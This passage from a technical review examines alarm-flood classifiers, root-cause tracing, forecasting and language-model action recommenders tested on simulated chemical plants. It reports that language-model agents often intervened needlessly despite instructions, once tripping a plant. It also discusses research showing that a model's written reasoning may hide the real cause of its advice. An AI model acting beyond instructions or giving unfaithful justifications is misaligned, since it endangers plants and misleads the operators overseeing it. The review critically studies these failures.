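Software can learn what all the floods from one fault have in common, instead of finding the single closest past flood. This makes it less dependent on any one record, but engineers first have to sort the past floods into classes.

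Manca and Fay, in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* (2024), compared five alarm flood classifiers on the Tennessee-Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a real chemical plant. The data came from 300 simulated upsets. After preparation, they contained 310 alarm sequences in 14 classes, plus a few that fitted no class.

Their own method uses the times when each alarm switches on and off. It slides hundreds of short numerical patterns, called convolutional kernels, along this record and measures how well each one fits. A simpler classifier then learns which measurements go with which fault. The other four methods use narrower information, as the table shows. The figures are the median share of known floods that each method classified correctly. In this part of the test, the software always had to choose a known class.

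| What the method compares | Complete flood | First ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Which alarms sounded | 92% | 63–66% |
| When each alarm first sounded | 87% | 63–66% |
| How often and how early each alarm sounded | 77% | 20% |
| Which alarms were on at the same time | 80% | 63–66% |
| Many patterns in how alarms switch on and off | 100% | 63–66% |

The right-hand column matters most to an operator. The best methods needed one to two hours to reach their highest accuracy, but the operator of the hypothetical reactor had seven minutes. Even the method that eventually reached 100 per cent accuracy was wrong about a third of the time after ten minutes. Some faults look alike at first. *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021) reported the same difficulty with another type of classifier, which could not reliably distinguish two of its faults using fewer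 than 12 alarms.

The simulated plant also had fairly low alarm rates and no chattering alarms, because the researchers had already applied filters and deadbands. A real flood contains more irrelevant alarms. But a serious fault in a real plant may also produce more alarms in ten minutes than in the simulation, which would give the software more data.

Manca and Fay tested their method on faults that were absent from the training data. They removed each of the 14 classes from training in turn and checked whether the software recognised its floods as new. With the best setting, the method had a balanced accuracy of 95 per cent, which is the average of the share of known floods put in the right class and the share of new floods flagged as new. This is a strong result, but it applies to complete floods. The researchers also used the test results to find the best setting, whereas a plant would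 have to choose it before the new fault occurred.

Choosing the boundary around a known fault is hard because the same fault can look different when the plant runs at a different rate or makes a different product. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), which uses the Tennessee-Eastman data, describes how examples of one fault form several separate clusters. A boundary loose enough to include all of them may also include a new fault. The software then labels the new fault as a known one, which could mislead the operator.

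### Tracing the root cause

A causal network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, for instance from a stopped pump to low cooling flow and from there to a hot reactor. Engineers can draw it from piping diagrams, or software can estimate it from past data. A Bayesian network also gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its direct causes. The software can then work backwards from the alarms to the likely fault.

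Suppose past high-temperature alarms on the reactor came from a faulty thermometer in 50 per cent of cases, a failed cooling-water pump in 30 per cent and too much feed in 20 per cent. A low-flow alarm on the cooling water also sounds in 95 per cent of pump failures and 2 per cent of the other cases. If both alarms are on, the calculation is as follows.

| Cause | Share of past cases | Chance of low-flow alarm | Product | Probability now |
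|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty thermometer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 3% |
| Failed pump | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 95% |
| Too much feed | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1% |

Each final figure is the product divided by the sum of all three products, 0.299. If the low-flow alarm stays silent, the same method gives the pump 2 per cent and the thermometer 70 per cent. The method treats this silence as evidence, so the answer will be badly wrong if a state-based rule has suppressed the alarm or its sensor has failed. The software therefore needs a list of the alarms that are out of service. The method also divides 100 per cent among the listed causes, so a fault left out of the network cannot appear in the answer.

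*Industrial-Grade Time-Dependent Counterfactual Root Cause Analysis* (2024) adds a second check. Its software ranks the possible paths from a sensor reading to the alarm by likelihood, then estimates what would have happened if the suspected reading had kept its earlier value. In the paper's example, the alarm level would have stayed low, which supports the diagnosis. This was a proof of concept, and the estimate is only as reliable as the network used to make it.

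Learning the network from alarms alone is difficult because serious faults leave few examples. *LMT* (2026), which estimates causal links from the text and timing of alarm messages, used just 97 alarms from one week on a production machine. The machine often stopped at the first alarm, so there were few chances to see one alarm lead to another. A continuous chemical plant keeps running longer after a fault and produces more alarms, but many of them may come from the same few upsets.

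A simple rule can identify the cause of a burst of alarms more often than a language model. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) generated bursts of alarms on models of real telecommunications networks, so they knew the true cause of every one. The rule, which picks the device that raised the earliest critical alarm, was right 65 per cent of the time. A language model was right 60 per cent of the time with the same information, and 62.5 per cent when it could also query a map of the network. On real alarms from a telecom operator, the rule was right in 77 per cent of cases.

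The rule would probably do worse in a chemical plant, where the first alarm may only be a symptom. But the rule takes one line of code, so vendors of diagnostic software should be able to show that their product outperforms it on the plant's own records.

Language models can also explain a diagnosis that other software has made. Liang and Sin (2026) propose this in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* because conventional systems often produce raw numbers that need a lot of interpretation. The diagnosis and the explanation need separate tests, since a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as clearly as a correct one.

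### Forecasting when a reading will cross its limit

Forecasting software uses sensor readings and can warn of the first alarm, before there is any flood to match. The simplest forecast extends the current trend in a straight line. If the reactor is at 189 °C and warming by 1.5 °C a minute, it will reach its 195 °C alarm limit in four minutes.

Small errors in the estimated trend greatly change the predicted time to the alarm. If the temperature is rising by between 1 and 2 °C a minute, it will reach the limit in three to six minutes. The control system may also open the cooling valve further and stop the rise before the alarm sounds, so a good forecast has to allow for what the controls will do.

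Machine-learning models are designed to do this by learning from many readings at once. For example, *Leveraging Temporal Fusion Transformers and Domain-Specific LLMs for Real-World Industrial Sensor Forecasting* (Ben Yosef, 2025) describes a model trained on three months of data from a working industrial plant and combined with a language model that interprets the forecasts. Three months of data mostly cover normal operation and probably include few serious upsets, when the usual relationships between readings are most likely to break down.

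### Why most warnings of a rare fault are false

A further problem for software that watches the plant continuously is that nearly all the periods it checks are normal. Suppose it checks 10,000 ten-minute periods, or about 69 days, and 1 per cent of them contain a fault. The software detects 95 per cent of faults (its sensitivity) and gives a false warning in 5 per cent of normal periods (its false-positive rate).

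It then detects 95 of the 100 faults, but it also gives false warnings in 495 of the 9,900 normal periods, or 5 per cent. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, or 16 per cent, are right. The operator gets about seven false warnings a day, and may well stop checking them. The next table shows how the result changes with the other figures while sensitivity stays at 95 per cent.

| Periods with a real fault | False-positive rate | Warnings in 10,000 periods | Warnings that are right |
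|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 194 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 105 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 509 | 2% |

Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even if the software detected every fault, only 17 per cent of its warnings would be right. Developers gain far more by reducing false positives. They can also run the software only when a fault is already likely. Flood-matching software does this by waiting until ten alarms have occurred within ten minutes, but this means it starts late.

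The same problem appeared in real data from an ammonia plant. The site is in the upper tier of the European Union's Seveso rules, which cover places that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. In *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response*, Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues (2021) wanted to predict which alarms would come back after an operator acknowledged them. They counted an acknowledgement as a target if another alarm from the same source followed within 30 minutes. Operators could then use the model to focus on problems that were likely to return.

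The model was trained on two thirds of 26,473 alarm records from 2017 and tested on the rest. Only 41 of the 8,824 test records were targets. The model was right 99.5 per cent of the time, but always predicting "no" would have been equally accurate. With the usual cut-off, which gives a warning when the estimated probability exceeds 50 per cent, the model found two of the 41 targets, and half of its warnings were wrong.

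The researchers then lowered the cut-off to 1.2 per cent. The model now flagged 110 records and found about 90 per cent of the targets, and 34 per cent of its warnings were correct. This is a useful improvement for such a rare event. However, the researchers chose the new cut-off on the same records they tested it on, so it may not work as well on new ones. The test records also included new alarms and cleared alarms, which could never be targets and may have been easy to rule out.

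Most of the plant's records came from a period when a total power failure forced an emergency shutdown, and the researchers did not separately test the model on kinds of upset absent from its training data. A recurring alarm also does not prove the operator did the wrong thing. The operator may have acknowledged it and dealt with something more urgent first, or the reading may have been hovering near its limit.

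### An experiment with early warnings

Even a correct prediction may not help the person who receives it. Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* with 61 chemical engineering students in Singapore. The students watched a simulated depropaniser, a distillation column that separates propane and similar light molecules from heavier ones. Eight of its 23 measurements had alarms.

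Each student diagnosed six faults, three with ordinary alarms alone and three with an extra display that listed alarms expected shortly. The order of the two sets was random. The first fault in each set was for practice and did not count, but the students did not know this, or that the study was about early warnings. For each fault they chose a cause from nine options, including "none of the above". A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong answer from the right part of the column scored 0.5.

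In one scenario, the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column gradually lost performance. The first alarm, for high temperature at the top, sounded after 24 seconds, but students with the extra display saw a warning after 10 seconds. Across the four scored faults, warnings came an average of 28 seconds before the alarms.

| Measure | With early warning | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
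| Mean time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds | 0.033 |
| Median time to diagnosis | 101 seconds | 126 seconds | not separately tested |
| Mean accuracy score | 0.648 | 0.701 | 0.174 |

Students diagnosed the fault about 20 seconds sooner with early warnings. If the warnings had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about three times in a hundred (p = 0.033). However, the test treats every answer as independent, even though each student gave several. Accuracy fell slightly with the warnings, but this could easily be due to chance.

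The time saved is close to the lead time of the warnings, the first of which came 12 to 31 seconds before the first alarm in each scenario, or 18 seconds on average. This suggests that students diagnosed the fault sooner because they received the same information earlier, not because they reasoned faster. Adhitya and colleagues explain the result the same way.

Early warnings may have made the weakest students less accurate. The researchers divided the students into three groups by total score. With the warnings, the accuracy of the 20 lowest scorers fell from 0.46 to 0.29, while that of the top group stayed at 0.94. The low scorers also opened fewer readings with the warnings, but 89 per cent of those were relevant, compared with 78 per cent without. The warnings seem to have focused their attention without helping them understand what they saw. They may also have answered too soon.

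This subgroup result is exploratory. The researchers formed the groups after the experiment, using the same scores they then compared, and reported no significance test for the fall. Students in the top group had scored at least 3.5 points out of 4, so their accuracy could hardly have dropped under either condition. A new experiment would have to measure skill beforehand to test whether less skilled people do worse with early warnings.

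The test conditions also favoured the warnings. Every scenario contained a fault, and in the four scored scenarios every listed warning came before a real alarm, so the students never faced the false warnings that a continuous detector would produce in normal operation. Over three quarters of them found the predictions helpful, even though the students' accuracy did not improve.

Students may also behave differently from experienced operators, who know their plant better but supervise far more equipment. These students only had to name the fault. Adhitya and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which participants also act on their diagnosis and researchers measure how long the plant stays abnormal. A quick but wrong diagnosis would then worsen the warning system's results, because the plant would take longer to recover.

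## How does an AI system work out what action to recommend?

After a correct diagnosis or an early warning, the operator still has to choose a response, and a recommender proposes one. Some recommenders calculate the action with the lowest expected cost, using a model of the plant that engineers wrote by hand. Others use a language model to propose an action and separate software to check it. Hand-built models are easier to inspect but cover few faults. Language models can respond to a wider range of faults, but in tests they often intervened when they should have left the plant alone.

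### Calculating the action with the lowest expected cost

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In the simplest of its three fault scenarios, a pump draws methanol out of a storage tank while nitrogen flows in to fill the space. Then the automatic pressure control fails and the nitrogen flow drops. The pump keeps running, so the pressure in the tank falls and the tank could eventually collapse.

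The recommender is built around a dynamic influence diagram. An influence diagram extends a Bayesian network, the kind of model also used to trace root causes, by adding the decisions open to the operator and a cost for each outcome. It is dynamic because the network repeats for each time step, in this case ten steps of one minute, each starting from the result of the one before.

The software first checks whether the readings fit together. In automatic mode, nitrogen normally flows at about 4 cubic metres an hour, so a low flow in that mode is suspicious. To measure how badly the readings fit, the software multiplies their separate probabilities, divides by the probability of seeing them together, and takes the logarithm. A result above zero, called a conflict, means that the readings occur together less often than they would by chance.

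Suppose the control is in automatic 90 per cent of the time, the flow is low 5 per cent of the time, and both are true 1 per cent of the time. The score is ln(0.90 × 0.05 / 0.01) = ln 4.5 = 1.5, which indicates a conflict. The software then adds a possible fault, such as a control failure, and recalculates. If the control has failed 1 per cent of the time, and all three conditions occur together 0.9 per cent of the time, the score becomes ln(0.90 × 0.05 × 0.01 / 0.009) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. The negative score means that a control failure explains the conflict, so the software reports that fault.

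Next, the diagram projects the pressure in the tank with the gas law:

*P* = 8,314 × 298 × *M* / (28 × *V*)

*P* is the pressure in pascals, *M* the mass of nitrogen in kilograms and *V* the volume of gas in cubic metres. The temperature is 298 kelvin, and 28 is the molar mass of nitrogen. If no nitrogen enters, *M* stays the same and the pressure falls as the pump increases *V*. Suppose the pressure starts at 101,900 pascals, in the middle of the model's safe band, and the gas space grows by 0.6 per cent of its original volume each minute. In the ninth minute the pressure drops below 96,800 pascals, the level below which the model treats an accident as certain. The ten-minute projection would therefore show the danger from the start.

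The diagram does this with probabilities instead of single values. It divides each quantity into intervals. To fill in its tables, the researchers took 25 sample values from each interval, applied the formula and counted how often the result fell into each pressure band.

For every possible decision, the diagram multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. The example below uses the interval their software chose, from 4 to 7, with invented probabilities and the same cost for a collapse as for an explosion.

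| Nitrogen setting (m³ an hour) | Chance of collapse | Chance of explosion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.5 | 40% | 0% | $400,000 |
| 1.5 to 4 | 10% | 0% | $100,000 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.5% | 0.5% | $10,000 |
| 7 to 10 | 0% | 8% | $80,000 |

The software picks a flow of 4 to 7 because it has the lowest expected cost or, in decision theory terms, the highest expected utility. This makes physical sense, since the normal flow is about 4 and the tank needs somewhat more to regain lost pressure.

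### Narrowing the interval to one value

The top of that interval is 75 per cent higher than the bottom, so the operator would still have to pick a setting. A second program, a reinforcement-learning agent, picks the setting. It learned by trial and error on the simulated process. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain that each agent specialises in one abnormality, and the influence diagram activates that agent only when the diagram detects the abnormality. Specialising makes training faster and reduces the data it needs.

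The agent receives the readings and control actions from the two most recent steps and outputs a single number. At each step it gets a penalty equal to the total gap between the readings and their targets. Training favours actions that keep the sum of these penalties small, with later penalties counting slightly less.

Suppose a setting of 5.6 leaves the pressure 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 kilopascals from its target over three steps. A setting of 7 corrects the pressure faster but overshoots, with gaps of 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0. If each step counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, the weighted gaps add up to 1.0 + 0.54 + 0.16 = 1.70 for 5.6 and 1.0 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.99 for 7. Training would therefore steer the agent towards 5.6.

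In the nitrogen scenario, the agent proposed 5.6 cubic metres an hour. This lies between 4 and 7, so the recommender advised the operator to turn off the automatic control and set the flow to 5.6. It also displayed the fault and its possible consequences. If the agent had proposed 7.4, the software would have discarded the number and shown the interval instead.

This rule limits the harm the agent can do, which matters because nobody can easily inspect how a neural network arrives at a number. But the rule only checks that 5.6 is inside the interval, not that it is better than 5.0. If the diagram has identified the wrong fault, the interval may be wrong, in which case the check will not help.

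In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, but the diagram first points to a controller failure because the initial readings look the same for both faults. The flow is still low when the software checks again ten seconds later, so it changes the diagnosis and recommends the backup supply. The backup takes two minutes to start, and in the meantime the software recommends reducing pump power so that the pressure falls more slowly. The wrong diagnosis does little harm because the software corrects it within seconds. In an overheating reactor, a wrong first action could take much longer to notice and be harder to reverse.

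### Why a hand-built model covers so few faults

Finer intervals would give more precise advice, but they make the probability tables grow very quickly. If a quantity and its two direct causes each have ten intervals, the table needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 probabilities. With 20 intervals each, it needs 8,000, and with 20 intervals and four causes, it needs 3.2 million. The network includes intermediate quantities, such as the mass of nitrogen, to keep the tables manageable by limiting how many causes act directly on any one result. Repeating the network for ten time steps adds to the computing time.

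Someone also has to write the equations for each part of the plant. In the third scenario, a temperature control fails in the heat-recovery section while the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating. Mietkiewicz and colleagues judged that modeling the entire process was not feasible within their project, so they built a smaller model for this fault alone. If the model's first suggestion does not work, it recommends calling the supervisor. Where physical equations did not provide the probabilities, the researchers used their own assumptions, which they plan to revise.

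The simulated plant has 80 alarms, but the recommender handles only three faults. A more general model could cover more of the plant, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues expect its recommendations to be more generic. The method therefore suits a handful of serious faults that engineers already understand well. For those faults, engineers should also consider whether a good written procedure would be enough.

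### What a language-model agent receives and may do

A language model contains general knowledge about pumps and reactors, so engineers do not have to write out the response to each fault in advance. They still have to supply facts about the particular plant and limit what the model can change. Three papers from 2026 tested language-model agents of this kind on simulated plants.

*OperAItor* uses a plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then purifies the acetone in a distillation column. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the Tennessee-Eastman process, on which Manca and Fay also tested their flood classifiers. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) uses two smaller systems: a set of four connected tanks for mixing liquids and a stirred reactor with a cooling jacket.

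In *OperAItor*, a statistical program compares 42 signals with their normal pattern. When it confirms a departure, a diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and the software looks up the related equipment and possible remedies in a database of linked facts. A language model receives this information, along with the current readings and limits, and returns up to three commands and a justification. The model can change a controller's target, change the feed rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing.

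Alhazmi's model receives a summary of the last four hours, with recent trends and an estimate of how soon each reading will reach its limit. It has to pick one of 12 diagnoses and one action. It can change targets, turn on two control functions that engineers designed beforehand, run one of four prepared procedures, or shut the plant down in an orderly way. In Vyas and colleagues' system, one language-model agent chooses the state that the plant should move to, and another chooses the valve positions, pumps or control targets to get there.

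Small changes to the summary can greatly affect what the model does. In Alhazmi's first version, the summary showed the required product grade and the actual grade as separate numbers. In three runs with a new grade target, the model did nothing and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added the difference between the two numbers to the summary, without changing the model or its instructions, and the average error in those runs fell to 0.2 points.

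An AI system also needs correct facts about the plant. In *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, Fu and Gabriel (2026) first tried to reconstruct a plant's control logic by having an AI model read 6,979 pages of printouts. Only 51 per cent of the connections it extracted were correct. The controls engineers then pointed out that the software that produced the printouts could export the same information in structured form.

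### Screening the proposal

An action can sound relevant and still make things worse. In one *OperAItor* scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the distillation column was leaking. An agent with no screen lowered the target for the drum's level, so the level controller drew liquid out faster. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened.

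*OperAItor* compares several ways to catch such mistakes. The simplest is to call the same language model a second time to approve or reject the proposal. This requires few resources, but the second call may repeat the agent's mistake.

Another screen uses fixed rules from *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging actions that language models propose in industry. Its premise is that a correct diagnosis can still lead to an unacceptable action. With each command, the agent must submit a record that names the hazard and cites evidence from the plant's log. The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. The rules check that the evidence exists, that the agent has the authority to give the command, and that the record covers the required steps of the operating procedure. In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 proposals that researchers had designed to be inadmissible. The rules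 do not predict what an action will do to the plant.

Simulation does predict this. A digital twin, which is a simulation that starts from the plant's current state, runs each proposal 30 minutes ahead and compares it with doing nothing. In one version, the software looks for the proposal that best restores normal operation. Another version combines the fixed rules with a safety margin, which is 1 at the normal reading and 0 at the limit where the safety shutdown system acts:

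margin = (limit − reading) / (limit − normal reading)

The column normally runs at 1.0 bar and shuts down at 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.14 bar with no action, the lowest margin is (1.35 − 1.14) / (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.60. A proposal that would raise the peak to 1.22 bar reduces the lowest margin to (1.35 − 1.22) / (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.37. The screen rejects it because the margin falls by more than 0.2, even though the pressure would stay below the shutdown limit.

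Alhazmi's simulation covers the next six hours. It rejects an action that would cause a shutdown, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or reduce an already thin margin on pressure or temperature. Vyas and colleagues also simulate each plan. If a plan fails, their software sends the reason to the language model and prompts it for another. After a fixed number of attempts, the software switches to a simple fallback.

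None of these agents can move a valve directly or override the safety shutdown system. The ordinary controllers still regulate the plant, and *OperAItor* has 11 interlocks, automatic protective rules that override the agent's commands at fixed limits. Six of them stop the plant. An interlock cannot repair equipment, though. If a vent valve is stuck, neither the interlock nor the agent can open it fully.

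### How the agents performed on simulated plants

*OperAItor*'s 20 scenarios use ten faults, and half contain two or three faults at once. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. *OperAItor* ran each scenario once with every combination of model and screen, 500 runs in total. The table gives the number of scenarios that still ended in a stop. "Repeated" means the agent could make a new decision every five minutes. In the other columns, it made one only after a new event such as a serious alarm.

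| Screen | GPT-5 nano, repeated | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Seconds per decision (GPT-5 nano, not repeated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 118 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| Fixed rules only | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 |

The agents clearly did better than no agent, but screening helped only in some cases. It helped when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly, and the fixed rules helped Llama, the smallest model. Without a screen, Llama did nothing in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, so filling in the required record may have guided it towards a usable command. For the other models, most screens made little difference. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a gap of one or two stops could easily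 be due to chance. The language-model judge made results worse in two of the five columns, which is a good reason not to rely on such a judge.

Many of the avoided stops needed only a simple action. Starting the standby pump generally prevented a stop in the four single-pump scenarios and helped in at least four scenarios with several faults. A fixed rule could also start the pump. Because *OperAItor* compares the agents only with having no agent, not with simple rules, its results do not show how much the language model adds.

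In some scenarios, every agent failed. Four of these involved a loss of condenser cooling, and a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. A controlled shutdown may be the best advice in those cases. Adding information, such as an operating manual, did not reliably help in follow-up trials on six failed scenarios. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still sometimes proposed drawing more liquid from a drum that was already running empty.

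Alhazmi's comparison is more demanding because it includes conventional alternatives. The Tennessee-Eastman plant has basic controllers, plus extra functions that correct the feed composition and cut production when the pressure gets too high. "Full conventional control" uses all of these. The language models started with the extra functions off but could turn them on. A scripted supervisor with nine fixed rules for responding to alarms had the same information and options as the language models.

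Each supervisor handled 13 scenarios under three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs of 48 simulated hours each. In 15 of the runs, the plant would recover without help, so the right decision was to do nothing.

| Supervisor | Runs without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15) | Final diagnosis correct | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control only | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
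| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The language models performed well compared with basic control alone, but full conventional control also avoided every trip, never intervened needlessly and produced more. Engineers had tuned it for this plant, and a plant with good conventional control would gain little from adding a language model to prevent trips. The models were better at diagnosis, since the scripted supervisor was almost always wrong about the cause. The supervisor still avoided trips, which shows that an action can work even when the diagnosis behind it is wrong.

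The most serious weakness was unnecessary intervention. Across the four configurations, the models intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that needed no help, even though the instructions told them to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and the summary included an exact forecast of what would happen if they did. Only one of these 40 interventions tripped the plant, but in practice an operator would have to assess each one and possibly reject it.

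That trip shows how a series of reasonable steps can go wrong. The feed composition was varying, and the plant would have coped without intervention, but GLM-5.2 diagnosed a combination of faults and made five changes in under six hours, including a 25 per cent cut in production. Together, the changes caused large swings in the liquid level further down the plant, and about seven hours after the last change, the level in a vessel called the stripper fell too low.

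The other two trips also came from the stripper's level. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort diagnosed a sticking valve and was slow to correct the feed composition. In the other, GLM-5.2 began with the right diagnosis and then abandoned it for a fault that did not exist. Every action that led to the three trips had passed the screen, which tested each action separately over six hours and so missed their combined effect over a longer period. With Sonnet-5 at high effort, removing the screen did not change the number of trips.

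Alhazmi suggests blocking any intervention when the forecast shows that the plant will recover by itself. But in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, such a rule reduced the share of time that the agent ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100 per cent to 41 per cent.

Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with two small, now rather old OpenAI models. They did not compare the models with a conventional controller. On the mixing tanks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs with a fault and GPT-4o-mini in 41. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. Average times per run ranged from 33 to 52 seconds across the two plants.

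Most of GPT-4o-mini's failures were of three kinds. It switched on a deteriorated main pump when the plan was to avoid it, took an unnecessary detour around equipment when only a sensor had failed, and kept proposing settings that failed in simulation when the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. None of those runs succeeded after the model was told what was wrong, although the same feedback helped GPT-4.1-mini. Plant staff therefore cannot assume that a model will correct a mistake once the software reports it.

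In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let DeepSeek-V4-Flash set new purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and compared it with model predictive control, a conventional method that uses a mathematical model of the process to plan its moves. The language model's accumulated error was at most about 36 per cent of the conventional controller's when the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, but about ten times the conventional controller's when the column had to hold steady against a disturbance. Rosenthal concludes that conventional control should handle ordinary disturbances and that a language model should be used only where the plant needs a new plan.

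### What the tests assumed

Of these recommenders, only the formaldehyde one was tested with people at the controls, 48 volunteers who were mostly students. None of the language-model tests had a human operator. Software carried out the accepted actions automatically, so these tests show whether the advice would work if followed exactly, but not whether an operator would notice, understand or accept it.

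Prediction was also easier in these studies than it would be in a real plant. The digital twin in *OperAItor* is an exact copy of the simulated plant. Alhazmi deliberately started the forecasts from the plant's exact state and included the disturbance under way, so that any remaining failures would come from the model's decisions or the screening. The measurements given to the model were still noisy. Vyas and colleagues told the agents where the fault was, and their simulation can only test a plan against faults that somebody has modelled. On a real plant, imperfect sensors and an inexact model would probably make the screening less reliable.

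The tests also simplify response time. *OperAItor* paused the plant while the agent was deciding. That plant stops about seven minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column fails. With Mistral 7B and the digital twin, a decision took 405 seconds on average, which would leave the operator almost no time to read the advice and act. Alhazmi put every accepted action into effect after three simulated minutes, regardless of how long the model took. Faster computers would shorten these delays, but a plant would still have to compare the total time for the decision and the operator's response with its own allowable response time.

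### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

An influence diagram calculates its recommendation from probabilities and costs, so the calculation itself explains the recommendation. An engineer can read these inputs, change one and see whether the recommendation changes. A language model often gives clear and convincing reasons for its recommendation, but these are more text generated by the same network, not a record of how it chose the action.

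The order of the text sometimes shows that a written rationale cannot have influenced the recommendation. In the answer format that Rosenthal lists, two purity targets come before the rationale. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the targets are already written when it starts the rationale.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but the answer may also depend on something in the question that is missing from the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives the example of a misleading hint that changes a model's answer without any sign of it in the reasoning.

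The same thing could happen in a control room. Suppose a reactor is hot because a pump has failed, and the shift log contains the remark "cooling valve sticking again". The model recommends working the valve back and forth, and justifies this with the rising temperature and low cooling flow. Both readings are correct, but a failed pump would explain them just as well. If the model recommends starting the standby pump when the remark is removed from the log, then the remark caused the original recommendation, and an operator who read only the justification would not have known.

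*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. Researchers can test part of this by inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, 2026). If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the reasoning to reach it.

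The results vary. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models often keep reasoning long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research that found reasoning is also frequently unfaithful in ordinary use, without planted hints, and that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. A good result on mathematics problems is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind advice will be faithful during a plant upset. Engineers would have to run tests like the one with the shift log on their own system.

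Operators can still use the stated reasons by checking them. If the advice mentions a low cooling flow, the operator can look at the flow meter. This catches invented facts, but not factors the model left out. Fu and Gabriel's assistant for two gas power plants makes such checks easier. Its language model interprets questions and explains results, while conventional software retrieves the evidence from the plants' engineering records.

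## Do operators perform better with fewer alarms and with recommended actions?

Advice helps only if an operator notices it, accepts it and acts in time, so the most important tests are those with people at the controls. Two experiments come closest to this question. In one, working operators at an ethylene plant reported less workload with about five alarms than with about 250, but the plant burned off about as much gas either way. In the other, a system that recommended actions helped volunteers, mostly students, respond much faster to two fairly simple faults, but it had no clear benefit in an alarm flood.

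### From one alarm to twenty in ten minutes

The usual limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is based largely on judgement. The Center for Operator Performance, a research group, worked with Craig Harvey of Louisiana State University to test it. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* describes the experiment, in which university students handled 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. Performance stayed the same up to ten alarms, but at 20, or one every 30 seconds, alarms began to queue.

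This supports the limit of ten, but only for alarms that take less than a minute each. The hypothetical reactor alarm took 330 seconds from the horn to the last action, so two like it would take 11 minutes. The students also worked for only ten minutes at a time, while an upset can last for hours.

### Eleven ethylene operators and a compressor trip

In *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, Simonson, Keebler and colleagues (2022) tested both fewer alarms and automated actions with 11 operators from an ethylene plant in Canada. The operators had between a few months and 30 years of experience. Each worked under every condition on a realistic simulator, in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's results across conditions. This matters in such a small group because skill varies so much.

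Every scenario began with a trip of the compressor that circulates propylene as a refrigerant. The operator then had to isolate the plant by closing valves and stopping pumps, while excess gas went to the flare. One valve, a different one each time, stayed open although the display showed it as closed, the same kind of false indication as at Milford Haven. The operator had to find this valve while still dealing with the trip.

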